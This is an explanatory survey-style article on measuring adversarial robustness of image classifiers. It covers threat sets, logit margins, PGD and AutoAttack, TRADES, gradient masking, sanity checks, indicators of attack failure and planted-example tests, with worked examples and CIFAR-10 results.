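# Diagnostics for adversarial robustness and local smoothness in image classifiers

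## What robustness diagnostics measure

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the change is usually too small for a person to notice, but it can make the network label a cat as a dog. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces attacks on learned classifiers back to 2004, when researchers got spam past linear filters by editing the messages. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term about ten years later, in work showing that surprisingly small changes were enough to cause errors in deep neural networks.

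Robustness diagnostics are the plots and statistics that researchers use to study a classifier under adversarial attacks. The main statistic is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after a stated attack. Robust accuracy depends both on how well the model resists and on how well the attack searches for changes that cause errors, and most diagnostics are meant to separate these two effects.

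### The threat set

Nobody can measure resistance to "small" changes without first saying what counts as small. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, use the standard definition. Take an original image $x$ made of $n$ pixel values, choose a norm and a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, and let the attacker use any image in

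$$S(x)=\{x'\in[0,1]^n : \|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon\}.$$

This is the threat set, in which the condition $x'\in[0,1]^n$ keeps every pixel value within its legal range. The choice of norm matters because each norm measures the change to the image differently. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, regardless of how many values change. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that differ.

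Most papers use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs (32 by 32 pixels) in ten classes such as airplane, cat, frog and truck, with 10,000 test images. The usual threat set is ℓ∞ with $\varepsilon=8/255$, which lets the attacker change each of an image's 3,072 colour values, on a scale from 0 to 255, by at most 8 in either direction. Some papers use $\varepsilon=0.031$, which is slightly smaller. The attacker normally knows the network and all its weights (a white-box attack), and any wrong label counts as a success (an untargeted attack).

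### Scores, margins and divergence

A classifier with $K$ classes produces one raw score per class, the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$, and predicts the class with the highest. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Training usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the true class. Two margins measure how far the true class is ahead of its nearest rival:

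$$\text{logit margin}=z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i,\qquad \text{probability margin}=p_y-\max_{i\ne y}p_i.$$

Suppose a three-class network looks at a picture of a cat, before and after an attack, and gives these invented scores:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Margin for "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logits | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Clean probabilities | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 | 0.730 |
| Attacked logits | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
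| Attacked probabilities | 0.348 | 0.574 | 0.078 | −0.226 |

The clean margin is 2.0 logits and the adversarial margin is −0.5, which is negative because the attack worked. Both margins are measured relative to the true class, whereas *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the second-highest logit from the highest, regardless of the true class. Under that convention, the attacked cat image would have a margin of +0.5, and the plot would show a mildly confident decision instead of an error.

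Logit margins also depend on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit in the example changes no predictions, but it raises the clean logit margin from 2.0 to 4.0 and the probability margin from 0.730 to 0.962. One network may therefore have larger logit margins than another only because its logits are larger.

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. For probabilities $p$ and $q$, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms),

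$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

In the cat example, the divergence is 0.54 nats with the clean prediction first and 0.67 nats with the attacked prediction first, so any reported divergence needs to include the order. The formula doesn't use the true label, so a network that misclassifies the cat as a dog has zero divergence if its probabilities are the same before and after the attack.

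The input margin is a different sort of quantity, since it lives in the space of images:

$$d_{\mathrm{in}}(x)=\inf\{\|\delta\|_p : \text{the label of } x+\delta \text{ differs from the label of } x\}.$$

If a correctly classified image has an input margin above $\varepsilon$, no attack within the threat set can succeed on it. Ngnawé and colleagues note that computing the input margin exactly is intractable for deep networks in general. An adversarial example at distance 5/255 shows only that the input margin is 5/255 or less. The logit margin takes one run of the network to compute, so people keep trying to use it as a substitute.

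### How attacks search

The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both testing and training. In the ℓ∞ setting it runs as follows:

1. Pick a random starting point in the threat set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value. Its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss.
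3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has gone more than $\varepsilon$ from the original or out of the legal range. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from 2 for the chosen number of steps, then check the label. If the budget allows, restart from another random point.

In symbols, with $\Pi_{S(x)}$ for the projection and $f$ for the network's output,

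$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{S(x)}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{x^t}L(f(x^{t}),y)\big).$$

In an example of projected gradient descent (PGD), a pixel has an original value of 100, the radius $\varepsilon$ is 8 levels and the step size is 2. The random start moves the pixel to 105. If the gradient stays positive, the first step moves it to 107. The second step would move it to 109, but the projection returns it to 108, the upper limit. The pixel stays there until the gradient changes sign. The older fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image.

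Attack effort (the number of steps and restarts) is separate from the radius. Mądry and colleagues attacked one CIFAR-10 network with the threat set fixed at a radius of 8 levels. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD.

PGD can also fail because of a poor step size, a poorly chosen loss or gradient masking (gradients that do not lead to the adversarial examples that exist), and extra steps do not fix these problems. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to make such failures less likely without manual tuning. It combines four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size: one raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss that stays the same when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that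 alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients; it tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, for up to 5,000 queries. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four breaks it. Variety matters because one attack can miss adversarial examples that another finds. On one defended CIFAR-10 network, the cross-entropy version left accuracy at 89.48%, while the targeted version reduced it to 0.00%. AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models from published papers, and the drop was more than ten percentage points for 13 of them.

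### Adversarial training and TRADES

Most networks with real resistance got it by training on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write adversarial training as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x)}L(f_\theta(x'),y)\Big].$$

The inner part is the attack, which PGD approximates. The outer part adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the attacked images. This objective measures only the loss against the true label at the attacked image, with no separate term for the clean image.

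Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the problem up. Robust error, they point out, is the sum of natural error (images that the model gets wrong with no attack) and boundary error (images that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary). Their method, TRADES, has a term for each. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, describe the second term as a penalty on the KL divergence between the clean and attacked predictions. In that form the TRADES objective is

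$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L(f_\theta(x),y)+\beta\max_{x'\in S(x)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x')\big)\Big].$$

The first term penalizes errors on the clean image. The second penalizes changes in the prediction across the threat set, whether or not the prediction is correct. The inner attack starts from $x$ plus a little random noise, because the divergence and its gradient are both zero at $x$ itself.

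The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on CIFAR-10 with a small network (ResNet-18), accuracy under PGD rose from 26.53% to 50.64%, and clean accuracy fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

### Upper and lower bounds

A successful attack produces an image that anyone can check by measuring its distance from the original and running the network on it once. One misclassified image within the allowed distance is enough to show that the network is not robust at that original. A failed attack shows only that one search, with its particular steps and starting points, found no such image. If pixel values move in whole levels, a CIFAR-10 threat set at 8/255 can hold up to $17^{3072}$ images, while a twenty-step PGD run visits about twenty points.

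Robust accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound. The true figure, under the worst perturbation in the threat set, may be lower and cannot be higher. Only a certificate, a mathematical proof that covers the whole threat set (some use Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a network's output can change), gives a bound from below:

$$\text{certified accuracy}\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

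An attack gives an upper bound on a network's robust accuracy, and that bound can be loose even when it appears to have converged. Zhang and colleagues measured 56.61% robust accuracy on their main CIFAR-10 network using twenty steps of PGD, and 56.43% using a thousand. AutoAttack later lowered the figure for the same network to 53.08%.

AutoAttack also gives only upper bounds on robust accuracy, and other evaluations have lowered some of them. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, lists both the AutoAttack accuracy and the lowest known accuracy. A network built around a neural differential equation scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but 64.20% when evaluators added adversarial examples made on the ordinary network that it extends. The accuracy of k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the strongest activations in each layer, fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

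MeanSparse adds an operation that thins out the internal features of an already trained network. It appeared to raise the best CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack that replaced the new operation with a smoother one when computing gradients cut this to 73.10%, slightly below the model without MeanSparse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) ranks MeanSparse first by AutoAttack accuracy, while RobustBench ranks it second by best known robust accuracy.

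Where a certificate exists, the proven lower bound on robust accuracy can nearly meet the upper bound found by attack. RobustBench includes a five-layer network trained for verification, with a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack. Only 40 of the 10,000 test images remain undecided, but the network's clean accuracy is just 44.73%. Networks trained for verification lose far less accuracy on MNIST, a much easier set of handwritten digits. Croce and Hein report one with a proven robust accuracy of 93.32% and 93.96% accuracy under attack at a radius of 0.3. It was the most resistant MNIST model they tested.

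### What good models reach in 2026

In April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 was a very large convolutional network from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), described in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained it with the TRADES loss on real images and about 300 million synthetic ones. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June.

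| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, added to that network | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Neural differential equation | 93.73% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| Trained for verification | 44.73% | 32.64% | 32.64% |
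| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The average entry scores well below the top one. Bunzel counts 98 robust models in this track, with mean clean accuracy of 87.49% and mean robust accuracy of 53.44%. Their clean accuracy is on average about 7.6 points below that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or similar design. Robust accuracy is much lower on harder tasks. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the best model on RobustBench reaches 42.66% at the same radius.

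The table doesn't cover every kind of defence. RobustBench generally admits only deterministic networks that have usable gradients and run no optimisation loop at prediction time. Its stated reason is that other defences often just make gradient attacks harder. The table is still useful for judging new claims. A defence claiming 85% in this setting would be far above every entry, and the first thing to suspect would be that the attack used to evaluate it was too weak.

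### Three questions a diagnostic may answer

Someone looking at a robustness plot may want to know whether the model is robust, whether the attack was adequate, or why the model fails. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions can be almost useless for answering another.

A model's robustness depends on the whole threat set, so diagnostics can only provide the bounds above. An attack's adequacy depends on how well it searches that set, and an inadequate search is sometimes obvious from the accuracy figures. Teymourian and colleagues describe networks trained only against one-step attacks, whose accuracy under FGSM rises above clean accuracy while their accuracy under PGD falls to nearly zero. True robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, because the threat set includes the unaltered image. An FGSM accuracy above clean accuracy therefore shows that the attack was inadequate.

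The question of why a model fails arises only after an attack has succeeded. The leading network misclassifies 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images under AutoAttack. Its clean accuracy implies that 632 of those were already misclassified before the attack, so the attack caused the other 1,997 errors. Some of the failures may occur because the attack changed what the image shows. Bartoldson and colleagues had three members of their team and GPT-4 label the 2,629 attacked images, and judged that 727 no longer fitted their original label. Some had become ambiguous, and others clearly showed a different class. Excluding these 727 images raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three labellers from one research team is a small sample, but the finding suggests that a change of 8/255 is not always invisible. It also fits their estimate, based on how accuracy grew with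 model and data size, that robust accuracy on this benchmark will level off near 90% regardless of how much computing power is used for training.

In the cat example, an adversarial margin of −0.5 proves that the network is vulnerable at that image, and a researcher can go on to ask why. If the attack had produced a margin of +1.8, barely down from 2.0, the network might be very smooth around that image or the step size might have been wrong, and the researcher could not tell which from the margin alone.

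## Recording the data and checking that the attack worked

In the cat example, the attack ended with a margin of +1.8 either because the network was smooth or because the step size was bad. The final margin isn't enough to tell which, but a record of the run often is. If the loss never moved, the attack was stuck, and if it was still rising at the last step, the attack stopped too early.

### What to save for each image

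The attack computes most of the useful quantities anyway, so keeping them costs little.

| What to save | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Image number and true label | Comparing attacks image by image |
| Clean and attacked logits | Both margins and the divergence |
| Loss at every step | Checking that the attack converged |
| Best point found, and the step that produced it | Keeping adversarial examples that the attack later moved away from |
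| Gradient norm at the original image and along the path | Spotting zero or undefined gradients |
| Random seed, norm, radius, steps, step size, restarts, loss function | Repeating the run |
| Model weights and mode (training or evaluation) | Confirming that the attack saw the model under test |

For the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, both sets of logits and a hundred loss values per image take up about 5 megabytes, and the best attacked images take up about 120 megabytes. Logits are safer to keep than probabilities because a very confident network's probabilities round to exactly 0 and 1, which makes the logit margin impossible to recover.

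The best point on the path matters because PGD can cross into a wrong class and then return to the correct one. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found that the PGD code in four widely used libraries (Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks) returned the last point even when an earlier one had fooled the network. In their rerun of the original attack on k-winners-take-all, this error discarded a successful adversarial example for 23% of the images.

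Other mistakes show up only in the settings. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes an evaluation whose attack pushed the network away from its predicted label instead of the true label. When the network had already misclassified an image, the attack sometimes corrected the error, which raised the measured accuracy. Another evaluation left the batch-normalisation layers in training mode, where they rescale features using statistics of the current batch, so the network's behaviour changed during the attack.

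Saving results per image also makes it possible to compute a stricter robust accuracy, which takes the worst attack for each image before averaging. Suppose attack A breaks images 1 and 2 out of four, and attack B breaks only image 3. Robust accuracy is 50% under A and 75% under B, but it is 25% against an attacker who may use either one, because only image 4 resists both. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) recommend this measure in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

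### Gradient masking and its forms

Gradient masking makes a network look robust without moving its decision boundary. Adversarial examples still exist, but following the gradients does not find them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from the ICLR 2018 conference and found that seven relied on this effect. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially.

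*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that follows necessarily from a defence's design, and it describes three forms. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because an operation has no usable derivative or the computation is numerically unstable. JPEG compression of the input causes this because rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere. Stochastic gradients come from randomness at prediction time. If a defence rotates or shifts each image at random, for example, a step that helps the attack against one draw may not help against the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise in very long computations, such as when a defence feeds a network's output back in as its next input many times.

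The cat example shows how easily limited numerical precision can shatter a gradient. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is that class's probability, minus 1 for the true class. If every logit is multiplied by 100, the clean scores become 300, 100 and 0, and the probability of "dog" falls to about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number in single precision is about $10^{-45}$, so the probabilities are stored as exactly 1, 0 and 0. Every entry of the gradient is then zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point. The attacked image from before now scores 150 for cat and 200 for dog, so the network still misclassifies it. The network would look robust under PGD even though it is exactly as vulnerable as before.

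Each form has a standard remedy. When one component has no useful derivative, the attacker runs it normally in the forward pass and replaces it with a smooth approximation, often the identity, when computing gradients (backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA). To handle randomness, the attacker averages the loss over many draws (expectation over transformation, or EoT). For the rescaled cat network, a loss computed from the logits is enough.

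Masking can also arise unintentionally. Networks trained on one-step attacks sometimes learn it. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plotted the loss of such networks along the gradient direction. The loss rises sharply close to the image and then drops, so a full-length FGSM step jumps over the peak. Boenisch, Sperl and Böttinger (2021), in *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy*, found masking in networks trained with differential privacy, which clips each training example's gradient and adds noise. With heavy noise and a high clipping bound, PGD's success rate against one small MNIST network levelled off after about ten steps and never reached 100%, even at a radius of 0.3. The success rate against a second architecture with the same privacy settings did not level off this way, so earlier reports that private training improves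 robustness do not hold in general.

### The standard sanity checks

A masked network tends to produce results that would be impossible, or at least very odd, if the attacks were working. The usual checks test for such results.

| Check | Why a working attack should pass |
|---|---|
| PGD lowers accuracy at least as far as FGSM | FGSM trusts one gradient for the whole distance; PGD measures it again after each small step |
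| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | An attacker who knows the weights can also run any black-box attack |
| A larger radius never raises accuracy | The larger threat set contains the smaller one |
| Accuracy falls to zero with no limit on the change | The threat set then contains images of every class |
| Random noise finds nothing that the attack missed | A guided search should beat chance |
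| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | The attack had already converged |

A typical run appears in *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024), which proposes a variant of adversarial training. Accuracy was 76.31% under one-step PGD, 43.65% under twenty-step PGD, and 59.17% under a black-box attack that transferred adversarial examples from a different network. For images that PGD had failed to break, testing a hundred random points in the threat set also found no adversarial examples. Accuracy at a radius of 255/255 was zero. This is the expected pattern, but a hundred random points is a light test, and Carlini and colleagues suggest at least 10,000. The last check in the table may also need more than one doubling, since some networks keep losing robustness between 10 and 200 attack steps.

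Gomes ran several checks on many CIFAR-10 networks at once. The black-box attack was SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss by comparing the network's outputs on copies of the image with small random changes. The table gives accuracy in per cent, at a radius of 8/255 unless otherwise noted.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | PGD | PGD, 16/255 | PGD, no limit | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
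| Undefended ResNet-18 | 97.5 | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained on PGD, 8/255 | 66.0 | 35.0 | 29.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 | 27.5 |
| Trained on FGSM, 16/255 | 71.0 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient clipping | 93.0 | 54.0 | 11.5 | 4.0 | 0.0 | 41.0 | 0.0 |
| Carmon and colleagues | 88.0 | 66.5 | 59.0 | 33.0 | 0.0 | 65.0 | 57.0 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 91.5 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 70.0 | 4.0 | 73.0 | 39.0 |
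| Feature Scatter | 87.0 | 71.5 | 67.5 | 61.5 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 39.0 |

The last three are published defences. Adversarial Interpolation fails the unlimited-change check, because 4% of the images survive an attack that may change them without limit. On Feature Scatter, PGD beats FGSM, the unlimited attack succeeds every time, and SPSA beats PGD by only half a point. That difference is too small to matter, because the accuracies move in steps of half a point or a whole point, which suggests one or two hundred test images. None of these results clearly shows that the attack failed, yet AutoAttack lowers the network's accuracy from 67.5% to 39%.

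Gomes suspected Feature Scatter of gradient masking, using an extra rule that there should be no large gap between a reasonable one-step attack and stronger ones. Feature Scatter's accuracies under FGSM and AutoAttack differ by 32.5 points. But the gap is 43 points for the undefended network, and nobody thinks that network masks its gradients. One large step is a poor attack on a very curved loss surface, so a wide gap shows only that FGSM is inadequate for that network.

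The black-box comparison can mislead in a similar way. SPSA reduces the undefended network's accuracy to zero, while FGSM, a white-box attack, leaves it at 43%. The check makes sense only if the white-box attack is iterative and well tuned, and with PGD the undefended network passes. Carlini and colleagues add that the comparison should hold image by image, with very few cases where a gradient-free attack succeeds and a gradient attack fails. RobustBench now marks a model whenever Square Attack finds a lower accuracy than AutoAttack's gradient attacks do. The absence of that mark is only weak evidence that the gradient attacks worked, because finding adversarial examples is harder without access to gradients and many black-box attacks fail on randomised models.

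Some defenders have rejected the checks as irrelevant. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) includes a defence team's replies to the checks that its evaluation had failed. In one reply, the team objected that gradient-free attacks lay outside the threat model. The team misunderstood the check, which uses a gradient-free attack to test the gradient attack. An attacker who holds the weights could run a gradient-free attack anyway.

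### Robust accuracy against radius

Accuracy at 8/255 is one point on a curve. Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed reporting the whole curve, which they define as the share of errors under the worst perturbation at each radius. Most image papers plot the accuracy instead, so the line starts at clean accuracy and goes down. To draw it:

1. Choose radii from zero up to the point where accuracy vanishes, with several below 8/255. An undefended network has often lost everything by then.
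2. Run the attack afresh at each radius and scale the step size to match. One common rule is 2.5 times the radius, divided by the number of steps.
3. Plot the accuracy from each run.
4. Plot a second line in which any image broken at one radius stays broken at every larger one.

Friedewald, Alla and colleagues (2026), in *When Normalization Selects the Sign*, carry their strongest smaller perturbations forward as in step 4, which is valid because any perturbation allowed at a smaller radius is also allowed at a larger one. The second line therefore gives the tighter upper bound on robust accuracy. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so a rise in measured accuracy reveals a failing attack, but only the first line can show one. When Gomes doubled the radius from 8/255 to 16/255 for the FGSM-trained network, its accuracy under FGSM rose from 77.0% to 88.5%.

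Another method is to search for each image's breaking point, the smallest radius at which the attack succeeds. If an attack succeeds at 8/255, fails at 4/255, succeeds at 6/255 and fails at 5/255, the estimate is between 5/255 and 6/255. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, using AutoAttack on 388 clothing images that all their models classified correctly. The height of the curve at a given radius is the share of images whose breaking point lies above that radius. Each breaking point is only an upper bound on the input margin.

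The slope of the curve of accuracy against perturbation size is often more informative than its height. In the pixel-reweighting paper, accuracy was 43.65% at 8/255, 10.70% at 16/255, 0.49% at 32/255 and zero at 64/255, so the first doubling removed three-quarters of the images still classified correctly. In Gomes's results, the same doubling removed 44% for the network from Carmon and colleagues, but only 9% for Feature Scatter and 5% for Adversarial Interpolation. Curves that flat imply that nearly every image that resists attack at 8/255 also resists at 16/255, but AutoAttack later broke more than a third of those images at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, a flat curve is a good reason to try another attack, though it doesn't prove masking, because a network could in principle have very wide input margins.

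True robust accuracy has known limits at the right-hand end of the curve. At a radius of 0.5 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, every threat set contains the same uniformly grey image. The network can give that image only one label, so true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes is at most 10%. At a radius of 1, every threat set contains every possible image, so true robust accuracy is zero unless the network gives every image the same label.

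Each curve describes robustness under only one norm. Göpfert and colleagues show that the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ curves for a linear classifier are stretched copies of one another, but that a curved boundary breaks this relation. When they place points at exactly ℓ2 distance 1 from a parabola, the ℓ2 curve jumps from no errors to all errors at a single radius, while the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ curves change gradually. The area under the curve, sometimes used as a one-number summary, depends on how the horizontal axis measures the change to the input. Friedewald and colleagues studied a small quantum-computing classifier that rescales its power-grid input data. Rescaling seemed to help when they fixed the size of the change to the raw measurements, but the ordering reversed when they matched a bound on the change after rescaling.

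### Six indicators of attack failure

The checks so far compare the results of whole attacks. Pintor and colleagues examine what happens during a single run, using quantities like those listed at the start of this section. They define six indicators, each equal to 1 for an image when something has gone wrong with the attack.

$I_1$ (unavailable gradients) is 1 if the gradient of the loss at the image is exactly zero or computing it returns an error, as happens with the rescaled cat network.

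$I_2$ (unstable predictions) measures how much the loss jumps about very close to the image. The researcher draws $s=100$ points within a distance $r=10^{-3}$, computes their losses $L_1,\dots,L_s$ and compares them with the loss $L_0$ at the image:

$$V(x)=\min\Big(\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\Big|\frac{L_0-L_i}{L_0}\Big|,\,1\Big),\qquad I_2=1\ \text{if}\ V(x)\ge 10\%.$$

$I_3$ (silent success) is 1 if the attack passed through an adversarial example but returned a point that is not one.

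$I_4$ (incomplete optimisation) tests whether the attack was still making progress. Pintor and colleagues write the attack as lowering a loss, so let $b_0$ be the loss at the start and $b_i$ the lowest value found by step $i$. For an attack of $n$ steps, with $k=10$,

$$D(x)=\frac{b_{n-k}-b_n}{b_0-b_n},\qquad I_4=1\ \text{if}\ D(x)\ge 1\%.$$

Suppose the loss starts at 2.00, reaches 0.50 at step 90 and ends at 0.48 at step 100. Then $D=0.02/1.52$, or 1.3%, and the attack needs more steps.

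$I_5$ (transfer failure) applies when the attacker works on a stand-in for the target model. It is 1 if the attacked image fools the stand-in but not the target.

$I_6$ (unconstrained attack failure) is 1 if the attack fails even with no limit on the size of the change.

Pintor and colleagues compute $I_1$, $I_2$ and $I_6$ on only ten images and report a problem if any of them is positive. They reran the original evaluations of seven defences on 100 test images each, then fixed the problems they found with the indicators.

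| Model | Positive in the original evaluation | Accuracy, original attack | Accuracy after fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | $I_1, I_6$ | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | $I_2, I_3, I_4, I_6$ | 67% | 9% |
| Random input transformations | $I_2, I_3, I_4$ | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | $I_4, I_6$ | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | $I_4, I_6$ | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | $I_1$, then $I_5$ | 74% | 1% |
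| Deep Neural Rejection | $I_4, I_6$ | 75% | 3% |
| Adversarially trained network | none | 48% | no fix needed |
| Undefended network | none | 0% | no fix needed |

In the last row, all six indicators stayed at zero for a plain network under a hundred steps of PGD, so they raised no false alarms there. Six of the seven defences were already known for flawed evaluations, so this is mostly a test on known cases. The exception is Deep Neural Rejection, which nobody had broken before.

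The indicators were still useful with automatic attacks. AutoAttack's cross-entropy version of PGD left defensive distillation with 99% accuracy, while the version based on differences between logits reduced it to zero. Against Turning a Weakness into a Strength, the cross-entropy version left 3% accuracy and the logit-difference version left 68%.

The thresholds need some care, partly because $V(x)$ divides by the loss at the image. A very confident network with a loss of 0.0010 would have $V=20\%$ if the neighbouring losses were 0.0012, an unimportant difference. The undefended network had a much higher average $V$ than the adversarially trained one (2.2% against 0.06%), though both were well under the threshold. The two noisy defences scored 41% and 100%. The definition of $I_2$ specifies a ball of radius $r$, but the published pseudo-code draws from a cube with sides of length $r$. In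 CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, a typical point in that cube is about $16r$ from the centre, so the two versions sample points at quite different distances.

$I_4$ doesn't detect an attack that never moves, because an attack with no recent progress looks converged. Defensive distillation had $D=0$ for this reason. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so $D$ is 100% if the attack made any progress. $D$ was 100% in the original ten-step evaluation of ensemble diversity.

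$I_6$ is the hardest to interpret. Pintor and colleagues applied AutoAttack's two versions of PGD to six published robust models. For every model, $I_6$ was positive on two to ten of the ten images, and they judged all six evaluations unreliable. Three of these models come from papers that Gomes also covered (Carmon, Wu and Sehwag, each with colleagues), and there a plain PGD attack with no distance limit succeeded on every image. The models could therefore be broken at large distances, but AutoAttack's PGD had failed to do it. In Gomes's table, AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 for these three is between 54.5% and 57%, close to what Pintor and colleagues measured. For these models, a positive $I_6$ looks more like a fault in how the attack behaves at very large radii than a sign that the accuracy at 8/255 is wrong.

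### A test with planted adversarial examples

All these checks wait for a symptom. Zimmermann and colleagues instead build a network that certainly has an adversarial example and see whether the attack can find it. The procedure for one test image is as follows:

1. Sample random points well inside the threat set and a few on its outer surface.
2. Run all of them, and the original image, through the defended network up to its last layer, and keep the features that come out.
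3. Train a new two-class last layer to separate the inner points from the surface points without any errors. If this proves impossible, skip the image.
4. Rescale the new layer so that its logits cover the same range as the old ones.
5. Attack the new network from the original image, with the same attack and settings as in the evaluation under test.
6. As a baseline, try about as many random points as the attack used queries.

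Every surface point is now an adversarial example within the radius, so if the search fails, the attack must be weak. To pass, the attack must succeed on at least 95% of images and do much better than random points. The defended layers are still in place, so whatever obstructs gradients in them also obstructs the attack here.

Testers can make the test harder by adding inner points, or easier by adding surface points or moving the new decision boundary away from them. On one defence, robust accuracy had been 32.32% under PGD, 8.16% under AutoAttack's improved PGD and 0.71% under the FAB attack. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder, the first two attacks began to miss planted examples, but FAB still found all of them. They advise starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. A tester could ease it too far, and the random baseline protects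 against that.

They tried the test on the original, inadequate evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 of those evaluations failed it. In the evaluation with batch normalisation in training mode, the attack found the planted example in only 4% of cases. After the team fixed the code and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 100% on the test and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

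Defences that reject suspicious images need two tests. In the first, the planted example must evade the detector. In the second, the attack must trigger it. An attack that ignores the detector will usually fail at least one of these tests. For one such defence, the original attack scored 26% and 63% on the two tests. An attack aimed at both the classifier and the detector scored 99% and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

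The two evaluations that wrongly passed the test show its limits. One attacked the predicted label instead of the true label. The test can't detect this mistake because the new two-class network always classifies the original image correctly, so the two labels are the same. In the other evaluation, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time however the team configured the test, so passing it was little evidence that the attack worked.

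An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences scored below 95%, perhaps because even stronger attacks exist. The original network's robustness should make little difference to the result, since the modified network is vulnerable by construction. An undefended network should therefore pass with any competent attack.

### Auto-ART and automatic screening

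Some recent tools are designed to run such checks automatically. AutoAttack now prints warnings when it detects randomness or zero gradients. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) presents a more ambitious attempt, an open-source framework released in April 2026. The framework screens a model for gradient masking before running any computationally intensive attacks. If it detects masking, it runs a shorter, targeted set of attacks instead of the exhaustive one, so a false alarm could weaken the evaluation.

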